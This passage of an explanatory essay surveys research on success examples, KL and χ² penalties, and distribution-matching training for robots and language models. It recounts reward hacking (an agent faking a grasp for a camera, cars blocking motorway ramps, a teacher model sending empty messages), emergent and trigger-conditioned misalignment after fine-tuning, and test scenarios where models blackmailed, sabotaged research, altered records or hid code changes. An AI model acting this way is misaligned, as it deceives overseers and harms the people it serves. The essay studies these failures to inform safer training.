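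Eysenbach and colleagues prove that matching the examples is a fixed point of this repeated process, meaning that a policy that already matches them can stay unchanged. They call the result quite weak. It assumes that the agent can spend all its time in example states, and it doesn't show that training will reach the fixed point. At the fixed point, every example state has the same score, so the scores don't correct the agent if it drifts away.

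### What pictures of success omit

Success examples show how a task should end but don't specify how the agent should get there. If the examples show only an empty table, a robot can match them by carrying a plate to the sink or by knocking it onto the floor outside the camera's view. Damage along the way counts against the robot only if it is visible at the end and the classifier has learned to penalize it.

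A target distribution over all the states the robot visits would also cover those on the way to the goal, but someone would have to supply it. A reward function can penalise broken plates, but only if its designer thought of them. Success examples cannot express such a penalty, so the designer has to combine them with something else.

Examples also don't show which of their shared features matter. Suppose the photographs of a tidy kitchen all show daylight, an empty sink and a closed window. The person cares only about the sink, but a robot might learn to close the window, or to leave the kitchen alone after dark. If the photographs share 20 such features, a rule could require any subset of them, so 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, fit every photograph. A failed attempt by the robot rules out only the rules that its result satisfies.

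When the examples are camera images, the classifier receives only an image, although the person wants the kitchen itself to be tidy. A robot could get a high score by holding a photograph of a tidy kitchen in front of its camera. VICE would add the resulting images to its examples of failure, but no classifier can separate them from images of real success if they are identical.

In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray of OpenAI described a similar case involving human judges. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging its behaviour saw only that camera's view. A second camera would have exposed the trick, though a more capable agent might find a way to deceive the judges from both views.

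Nate Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016) that if people teach human values to a highly capable AI system by labelling many outcomes as good or bad, the data will be ambiguous about anything that did not vary across the labelled cases. This may matter little for a system that only sorts ordinary photographs, because unusual cases are rare, but a system that searches for high-scoring outcomes can create unusual cases itself. Soares proposes that the system identify such ambiguities and ask people about them.

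### Learning the wrong goal from correct feedback

By 2022, experiments with game-playing agents had shown that agents can learn an unintended goal in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right end. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following, even though doing so earned it negative rewards.

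Both groups used correct rewards, so a reward function does not remove this ambiguity either. The agent learns from a limited set of scored experiences, and "reach the coin" and "run right" earned the same scores in all of them. A reward function does have one advantage, because it can still score the agent correctly in a new level, while a classifier trained on photographs might make the same mistake as the agent.

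### Narrow examples and broad changes

Researchers have since found more striking cases in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued for the eradication of humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

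Fine-tuning of this kind reduces KL(target‖agent) only for the prompts in the dataset. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless fits the examples as well as one that is malicious everywhere, so the examples do not determine which one training will produce.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrower outcome by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked the models more questions, which suggests that those differences were mostly noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the model fitted its training data more closely. They also cite Soligo and colleagues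 (2026), who found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

How far misalignment spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with openly available weights on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 test items for each. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift was

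(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore didn't score as broadly misaligned just because it gave more of it.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it unchanged. Even without these two, the average shift ranged from 0.079 to 0.306 across models trained on the same examples.

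For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models hardly changed, so the content of the answers, not further training itself, caused the change in the other models. Zhang and colleagues found a less clear-cut result with answers people wrote on a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

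The size of the reported effect also depends on the test. On the eight questions from the original study, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, though their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences might change if they repeated the training.

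*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples. The quick recovery depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the lengths were equal, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They had apparently responded to a feature of the examples that the researchers hadn't meant to teach.

### Where the misalignment appears

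Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the training data predicts the spread. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far its internal activity on each of 822 requests that people had sent to chatbots lay from its average on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to requests closer to that average. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

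These figures overstate how predictable single requests are, because Li and colleagues calculated the correlations from the averages of groups of up to 20 requests and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The pattern appeared in many layers, however, so it is unlikely to come only from that choice of layer.

The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote the same data both as requests for advice and as coding tasks. For instance, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a function that returned it. The coding format produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, with an average reduction of 52.5 per cent. This fits the finding about distance, because the test questions look more like requests for advice than like coding tasks.

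Li and colleagues use these results to argue against the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model a general "evil persona". When they told four models to act evil, without any fine-tuning, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero (−0.08). For fine-tuned versions of the same models, it was −0.75. But the models differed widely. One of them, Olmo, had a correlation of −0.66 when told to act evil and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so for that model the test doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

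A second test supports them better. Researchers can sometimes reduce misalignment by finding and removing a pattern of internal activity that accompanies it. Li and colleagues tried this on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own pattern cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the pattern found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent. The two datasets evidently activated different internal features, at least in this model.

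### Adding good examples

A developer who suspects that some training examples are bad might mix in many good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this can hide the problem. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent.

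The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write each answer as Python code. For models trained on 20 per cent insecure code, the misalignment rates rose to 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 31 per cent for GPT-4.1. Models trained on only 5 per cent insecure code still showed some misalignment. Training on good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, had a similar effect. Even after 10,000 good examples, models that passed the standard tests still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

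The good examples in these mixtures differed from the bad ones in format, so a model could fit both by behaving badly only when a prompt looked like code. Dubiński and colleagues also tried good examples much closer to the bad ones, using recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish included fish and were safe otherwise. A version of GPT-4o trained on these recipes, 20 per cent of them poisonous, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned.

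A good example therefore corrects a bad one only if the model can't easily tell their situations apart. The fish recipes differed from the others in one respect, and the model learned that difference as a trigger. To teach the model that fish dishes should be safe too, the developer would have to include safe fish recipes, and finding and removing the poisonous ones would be better still. Similarly, adding failures to a robot's training data helps only where the new examples distinguish the intended goal from the one the robot has learned.

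Varying the examples helps when it breaks a link between the goal and an irrelevant feature. Langosco and colleagues made the coin failure much rarer by moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels. The designer of the kitchen robot could take some photographs at night and some with the window open. But this requires noticing which irrelevant feature the examples share, which is easy when the feature is a coin's position and much harder when it is the length of an answer.

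### Examples and stated reasons

Developers can also tell a model why an answer is right. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) argues for this using data in which people choose the better of two answers. A choice may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so the choices do not determine the principle behind them. For example, two people might choose the same answer, one for its brevity and the other for its honesty. The data would record identical choices, even though the two would disagree about a long, honest answer.

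In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their tests placed a model in an invented situation where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of trials. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, and tried several variations.

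| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

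A token is a word or part of a word. In every example in the second row, the assistant refused to do wrong in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples reduced misbehaviour by only a third. Examples in which the assistant also explained its refusal reduced it far more. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples are unlike the test. They still worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

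The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the explained answers were probably better in other ways too. To produce them, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. For the advice dataset, a model also rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the answers still gave advice about ethical dilemmas, but misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so discussing ethics was evidently not enough on its own.

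They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of these documents demonstrated the correct behaviour in the test situations. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result. It describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the right action, another on as many in which they chose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. The documents included the reasons for the AI systems' choices. All three versions were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

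On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On more varied conversations, the model trained on good conduct and the one trained on bad conduct usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad conduct did better. On agentic tasks, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

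The two results do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues and left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in detail, and its models also learned from conversations. Either difference could explain why only Anthropic saw a clear benefit. Together, the studies support training on reasons as part of a larger programme, but provide little evidence that reading about good conduct is enough.

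Stated principles can also leave something undetermined. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully applying it to themselves. Giving a reason alongside a bad example can cause the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested "inoculation prompts", which present bad behaviour in the training data as acceptable, for instance by stating that the user asked for it. The prompts prevented misalignment on ordinary questions but then triggered it when they appeared, as did statements of similar form with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model being trained had written the answers or when the examples included its reasoning.

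Good results on one test also don't show that a model has learned the intended principle. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in situations very different from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. In later research published by Anthropic, AI agents in other simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

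### Asking the person

Soares proposes asking people about ambiguities, which could require relatively few questions. If a million rules fit the photographs, a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly leaves half a million, and 20 such questions leave about one. The program would have to ask about cases on which the rules disagree. For the kitchen, it might show someone a picture of an empty sink at night with the window open.

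Singh and colleagues' robot asked a few dozen questions per task. They contrast this with earlier work in which people compared pairs of behaviours, which took about a thousand questions even in simple simulations. But asking about high-scoring states catches only false successes that the robot has already reached. For example, if the robot had never opened a window, the program would not ask about an open one, and the ambiguity would remain until conditions changed.

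Asking before acting matters most when a mistake would be hard to undo. A robot that learns from its own failures has to break a plate before anyone can tell it that the plate mattered, but a robot that can predict the result could ask first. Asking works only if the right rule is among those the robot considers and the person sees enough to answer correctly. Singh and colleagues' robot asked people whether images from its own camera showed success, so they would also have said yes if it had put a photograph of a tidy kitchen in front of the camera instead of tidying the kitchen.

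## Whether staying close to a distribution limits reward hacking

A designer can also combine a reward function with a target distribution. The agent then learns to maximise the reward minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from a trusted or human-like base policy. Developers of language models routinely do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once a model can imitate text, they train it on a reward learned from people's judgements, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its distribution over answers and the original model's.

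The penalty can help if the reward is fairly accurate for ordinary behaviour and its worst errors occur in situations the base policy rarely reaches. Unlike most arguments for target distributions, this one has been tested on rewards known to be wrong.

### A reward that is accurate for familiar behaviour

In Laidlaw and colleagues' account, nobody can write down the true reward, so a designer writes a proxy for it. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Skalse and colleagues had earlier looked for proxies that no agent could hack, and found that only rescaled versions of the true reward qualify.

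One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the ramps leading onto the motorway, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp for long, so the correlation in ordinary traffic is no evidence about this case.

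Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let c be the correlation, and let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/c) [G − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the agent's distribution of states and actions from the base policy's, here without the factor of ½.

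The bound is positive if the proxy gain G is greater than √(1 − c²) times √χ². G can never exceed √χ², so the agent must achieve more than a certain share of the maximum proxy gain possible for its departure from the base policy. That share is 60 per cent at a correlation c of 0.8 and 95 per cent at 0.3. If the agent gains less than this, some true reward with the same correlation would go down, so the correlation alone cannot justify a lower threshold.

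The bound suggests training the agent to maximise

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − c²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. The theorem does not promise that the agent will improve on the base policy, and the designer can only estimate c, because it depends on the true reward.

### Comparing states instead of actions

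The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator in which an agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes to show why this can fail. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy, so the two look similar action by action, but over time the small reductions take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This raises a penalty based on the states reached but barely affects one based on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee a lower bound on true reward.

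For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the answer is the whole episode. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

χ² grows faster than KL, and this matters most in states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the base policy spends 0.01 per cent of its time in some state and the agent spends 10 per cent there. That state adds 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69 to KL(agent‖base) and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to χ². If the state were a thousand times rarer under the base policy, its contribution to KL would only double, to 1.38, while its contribution to χ² would rise to 100,000. Even a penalty that uses the square root of χ² would rise from about 10 to about 316.

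Neither divergence can be computed exactly over the states of a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to adjust the reward, and alternate between training the discriminator and training the policy.

### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose, the experiments also used a pandemic simulator, a language model and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the language model, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

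The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
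| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty did far worse than its base policy, and every kind of penalty prevented most of that damage. Penalties on states and actions together did better than penalties on actions alone in all four environments where the two differ. In the pandemic and glucose environments, penalties on actions alone barely improved on the base policy. The advantage of χ² over KL is less consistent. It is large in the tomato gridworld but small for the language model, and KL did better in two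 of three comparisons in the pandemic simulator.

The cost of caution also varies. With χ² on states and actions, the agent achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator. (The possible improvement is the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward.)

These results are for the best penalty weight, which a designer without the true reward could not find in the same way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on states worked over a wider range of weights, as did χ² penalties.

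In some tasks, there may be no penalty weight that works. Suppose the base policy scores 0 on the proxy, the intended policy scores 2 at distance 1 from the base policy, and a hacking policy scores 5 at distance 2. The intended policy beats the base policy only if the weight is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if it is above 3. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for suitable weights in four gridworlds, with ten training runs for each. Under a √χ² penalty, a suitable weight existed in every run for one gridworld and in none for the other three. When the policies chose actions by a different rule, a suitable weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of runs in the four gridworlds. The test ranked three fixed policies, so it doesn't show whether training on the penalised reward could have found a better one.

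*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with training for the worst case. The method still relies on a discriminator to estimate how often the agent visits each state, so errors in that estimate can weaken the protection against reward hacking.

### When the base policy is only a prediction

Laidlaw and colleagues take the base policy as given. For a language model, the policy a designer might trust is a person's, but the base policy is a network's prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a limit on KL(agent‖base) may then fail to keep a capable agent close to the person's policy.

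Part of the problem is that training a predictor only makes KL(person‖base) small, not KL(agent‖person). Suppose the person, the base policy and the agent all behave the same way, except that the person never does something the other two do 1 per cent of the time. Then KL(person‖base) is about 0.01 and KL(agent‖base) is zero, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The argument has four steps:

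1. Take a program that predicts the person well. A second program can copy it until some event happens for the first time, and then switch to seeking high reward.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer than the first.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can favour the first.
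4. When the event happens, the predictor still gives the second program some probability, and the agent can follow it at a limited KL cost.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first program's, and following it adds roughly 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms) to the KL divergence. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it seeks reward. The penalty averaged over a long episode can therefore be tiny even though the agent has completely changed its behaviour.

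More data about the person helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can satisfy the KL limit, but it does not show that every agent will find one. The result is a safety concern if very high reward requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to discover this. The ideal predictor is also impossible to run on a real computer.

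Other measures of distance do not necessarily solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more probable, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly. A χ² penalty would be much larger for the switch, since always following a program with a weight of one in a million gives a χ² of about a million. But it would still measure the distance from a prediction of the person's behaviour rather than from the behaviour itself.

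### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. An unmodified model, Mixtral, played the student, and another program scored how positive the student's replies were. The teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. The teacher's base policy was also Mixtral, and a fixed budget limited its KL divergence from that policy to 10 or 20 nats over the whole episode.

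The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. These exchanges used few tokens, so many such rewards could fit in a 256-token episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more exchanges.

As in the theorem, the teacher used most of its KL budget at the start. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added little KL divergence. In longer episodes the KL divergence per token was lower, but empty messages were just as frequent with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one.

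A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy would do about 1 time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would show a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student in this way. The agent playing the teacher was therefore probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the trained teachers with those from the unmodified model, and judged the unmodified model better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89 per cent with the 20-nat teacher. The experiment used few training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat teachers because it had not learned to earn much reward. The result also supports only part of the theory, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, which does not show that high-reward behaviour is usually simple.

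### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the cautious policy uses 0.6 and 0.1 and asks for help the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

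If the set contains the correct model of the person, the cautious policy gives no action a higher probability than the person would, and it gives zero probability to actions the person would never take. The agent's KL divergence from the cautious policy is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, so limiting the divergence from the policy also limits the divergence from the person.

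The probability of asking falls over time, quickly enough that the sum of its cubes over infinite time is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this policy for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. Comparing several separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

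### Language-model training as distribution matching

A KL penalty on a language model does more than slow its departure from the base model, because it also defines a target distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows this by rearranging the training objective. With a(x) for the base model's probability of text x and β for the weight of the penalty,

E[r(x)] − β KL(agent‖base) = β ln Z − β KL(agent‖target)

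where the target is p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Since Z does not depend on the agent, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(agent‖target).

Korbak therefore treats this kind of training as a special case of distribution matching. Distribution matching can use any target and either direction of the KL divergence. One family of methods, distributional policy gradients, minimises KL(target‖agent).

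The base model corrects a weakness of Millidge's proposal, in which many poor outcomes can outweigh a few good ones. If the base model rarely produces poor texts, the number of possible poor texts no longer matters. The base model protects less reliably against texts whose reward is too high. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.1 under the base model and a reward of 1, while an exploit has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 3. With β = 1, the target makes the exploit 7 per cent as probable as the good answer. With β = 0.25, the exploit becomes 30 times as probable as the good answer.

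Korbak notes that training can fail because the target doesn't describe what people want or because the model doesn't match the target. The first failure alone can cause reward hacking, because a model that matches a bad target perfectly reproduces its errors. Korbak also separates reward misspecification from distribution collapse, in which a model produces only a few texts. Collapse can occur even if the reward is correct, so preventing it is not evidence that a method prevents reward hacking.

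*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that when two answers to a question earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the base model. Suppose a faulty checker accepts both correct solutions and tricks, and tricks make up 5 per cent of the base model's accepted answers to some question. They will still make up 5 per cent after ideal training, whatever the weight of the penalty. Real networks, though, carry over what they learn from one question to another, which can lower or raise the share of tricks.

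### Training in proportion to an exponentiated reward

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlowRL* that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model repeat one successful kind of reasoning. Their target makes the probability of an answer proportional to the base model's probability times exp(βr), where a larger β now means a sharper target. KL-penalised training has a target of the same form, so the two methods differ mainly in how sharp the target is and how training approaches it.

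FlowRL samples answers and tries to make the following quantity zero for each of them:

ln Z + ln π(y|x) − ln a(y|x) − βr(x, y)

where x is the question, y is the answer, π is the model being trained and a is the base model. An additional network learns Z for each question. If the quantity is zero for every answer, the model matches the target exactly.

Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improved average results on mathematics by 10.0 per cent over GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with others to the same question, and by 5.1 per cent over proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found in *GFlowRL* that the network for Z contributed almost nothing. Replacing its output with random numbers left accuracy about the same. It also made training unstable, with extremely large gradients in 55 of 421 steps. Their method, GFlowRL, estimates ln Z from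 the answers already sampled for each question.

The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks. A language model scored diversity from 1 to 5.

| Training | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random numbers for ln Z | 36.2% | |
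| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO was smaller for larger models. On a model with 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL averaged 83.4 per cent and GRPO 82.4 per cent, though GFlowRL had trained for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

It is less clear that matching the stated distribution caused these gains. FlowRL did no worse when random numbers replaced ln Z, and in an artificial test it failed to reproduce a target distribution with three peaks. Part of GFlowRL's advantage comes from limiting the effect of unusual answers on each update. Without that limit, its accuracy fell from 40.9 to 37.0 per cent.

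Both methods also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, which makes the target much sharper than β alone would make it. If every answer had 1,000 tokens, an exact fit would multiply the effect of β by 1,000. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, almost all the probability would go to correct answers, in the same proportions as under the base model. That would preserve variety among correct answers but offer little protection against a trick that the checker accepted.

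### Matching stated frequencies

In those methods the reward determines the target. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the designer specify how often each category of answer should occur. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, sorts them into categories, and rewards those in categories that are too rare.

Under KL(agent‖target), the score is the same as in state marginal matching. If each of five languages should make up 20 per cent of answers and one of 16 sampled answers is in French, that answer scores ln(0.2/0.0625) = 1.16. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the researchers combine this score with a reward for correctness.

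Training a model with 4 billion parameters on correctness alone made it concentrate on Chinese in one mathematics dataset, on Spanish in another and on Python in a programming dataset. With MaD-RL, the model came close to an even split. It could also match a target of zero for two languages and a third for each of the other three, although simply rewarding the difference between target and observed shares worked less well than the scores based on KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

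This control lowered typical accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Some of that loss may come from the target itself, because the model solves problems better in some languages than in others.

A category can also disappear permanently, even when the target is correct. If its share falls to 2 per cent, a group of 16 answers will contain none of it 72 per cent of the time, and training cannot reward an answer that the model never produces. If all the answers in a group are in one language, they also get the same distribution score, which cancels out when the program compares them.

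### Targets that move with the model

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) identify another cause of lost variety. They interpret ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward as moving the model towards its own distribution restricted to correct answers. An ideal update would leave this target unchanged, but real updates use a limited sample, so random errors change the target along with the model.

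Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers half the time, and each update fits it exactly to two answers sampled from it. Half the time the two samples differ and the model doesn't change. Otherwise they are the same, and the model permanently loses the other answer. Averaged over many runs, each answer's share after one update is still one half, but the model's entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.35 nats. If the samples came from a fixed target instead, a later one could bring the lost answer back.

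Huang and colleagues prove that average entropy falls in this way under certain conditions on the updates. In experiments, entropy fell even when they gave every answer a reward of −1, which should discourage the most common answers most often. Techniques that reduce sampling noise slowed this fall in entropy during reinforcement learning.

Entropy can fall simply because a model has become more accurate, since correct answers are usually less varied than wrong ones. The harmful change is a loss of variety among the correct answers, so Huang and colleagues apply the KL penalty only within that group. This penalizes the model for changing the proportions among correct answers, but not for moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. On a small model trained on mathematics, this allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar amount of variety.

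The target can also be made to move deliberately. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes training as a game between a model and a target distribution. The target stays fixed for an ordinary reward, but it can also be the consensus among the model's own answers, which shifts as the model changes. Training three small models towards such a consensus raised their accuracy on school mathematics by 3.2 to 9.2 percentage points, without using the correct answers. The consensus still has to be right often enough, because training towards a wrong answer would make that answer more common.

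### Evidence on reward hacking in language models

Most of these language-model methods still rest on a reward, and their experiments mainly measured accuracy and variety.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRL and GFlowRL | A reward and a base model | Accuracy and diversity |
| MaD-RL | Category shares and, for the mathematics and programming tasks, a correctness reward | Fit to the shares and accuracy |
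| KL penalty among correct answers | A correctness reward and a base model | Accuracy and variety among correct answers |
| Consensus training | A base model and a way to compare answers | Accuracy |

A more varied model could still exploit a faulty reward in many ways. Testing for hacking requires a second, more reliable measure of success, as Laidlaw and colleagues used in their experiments.

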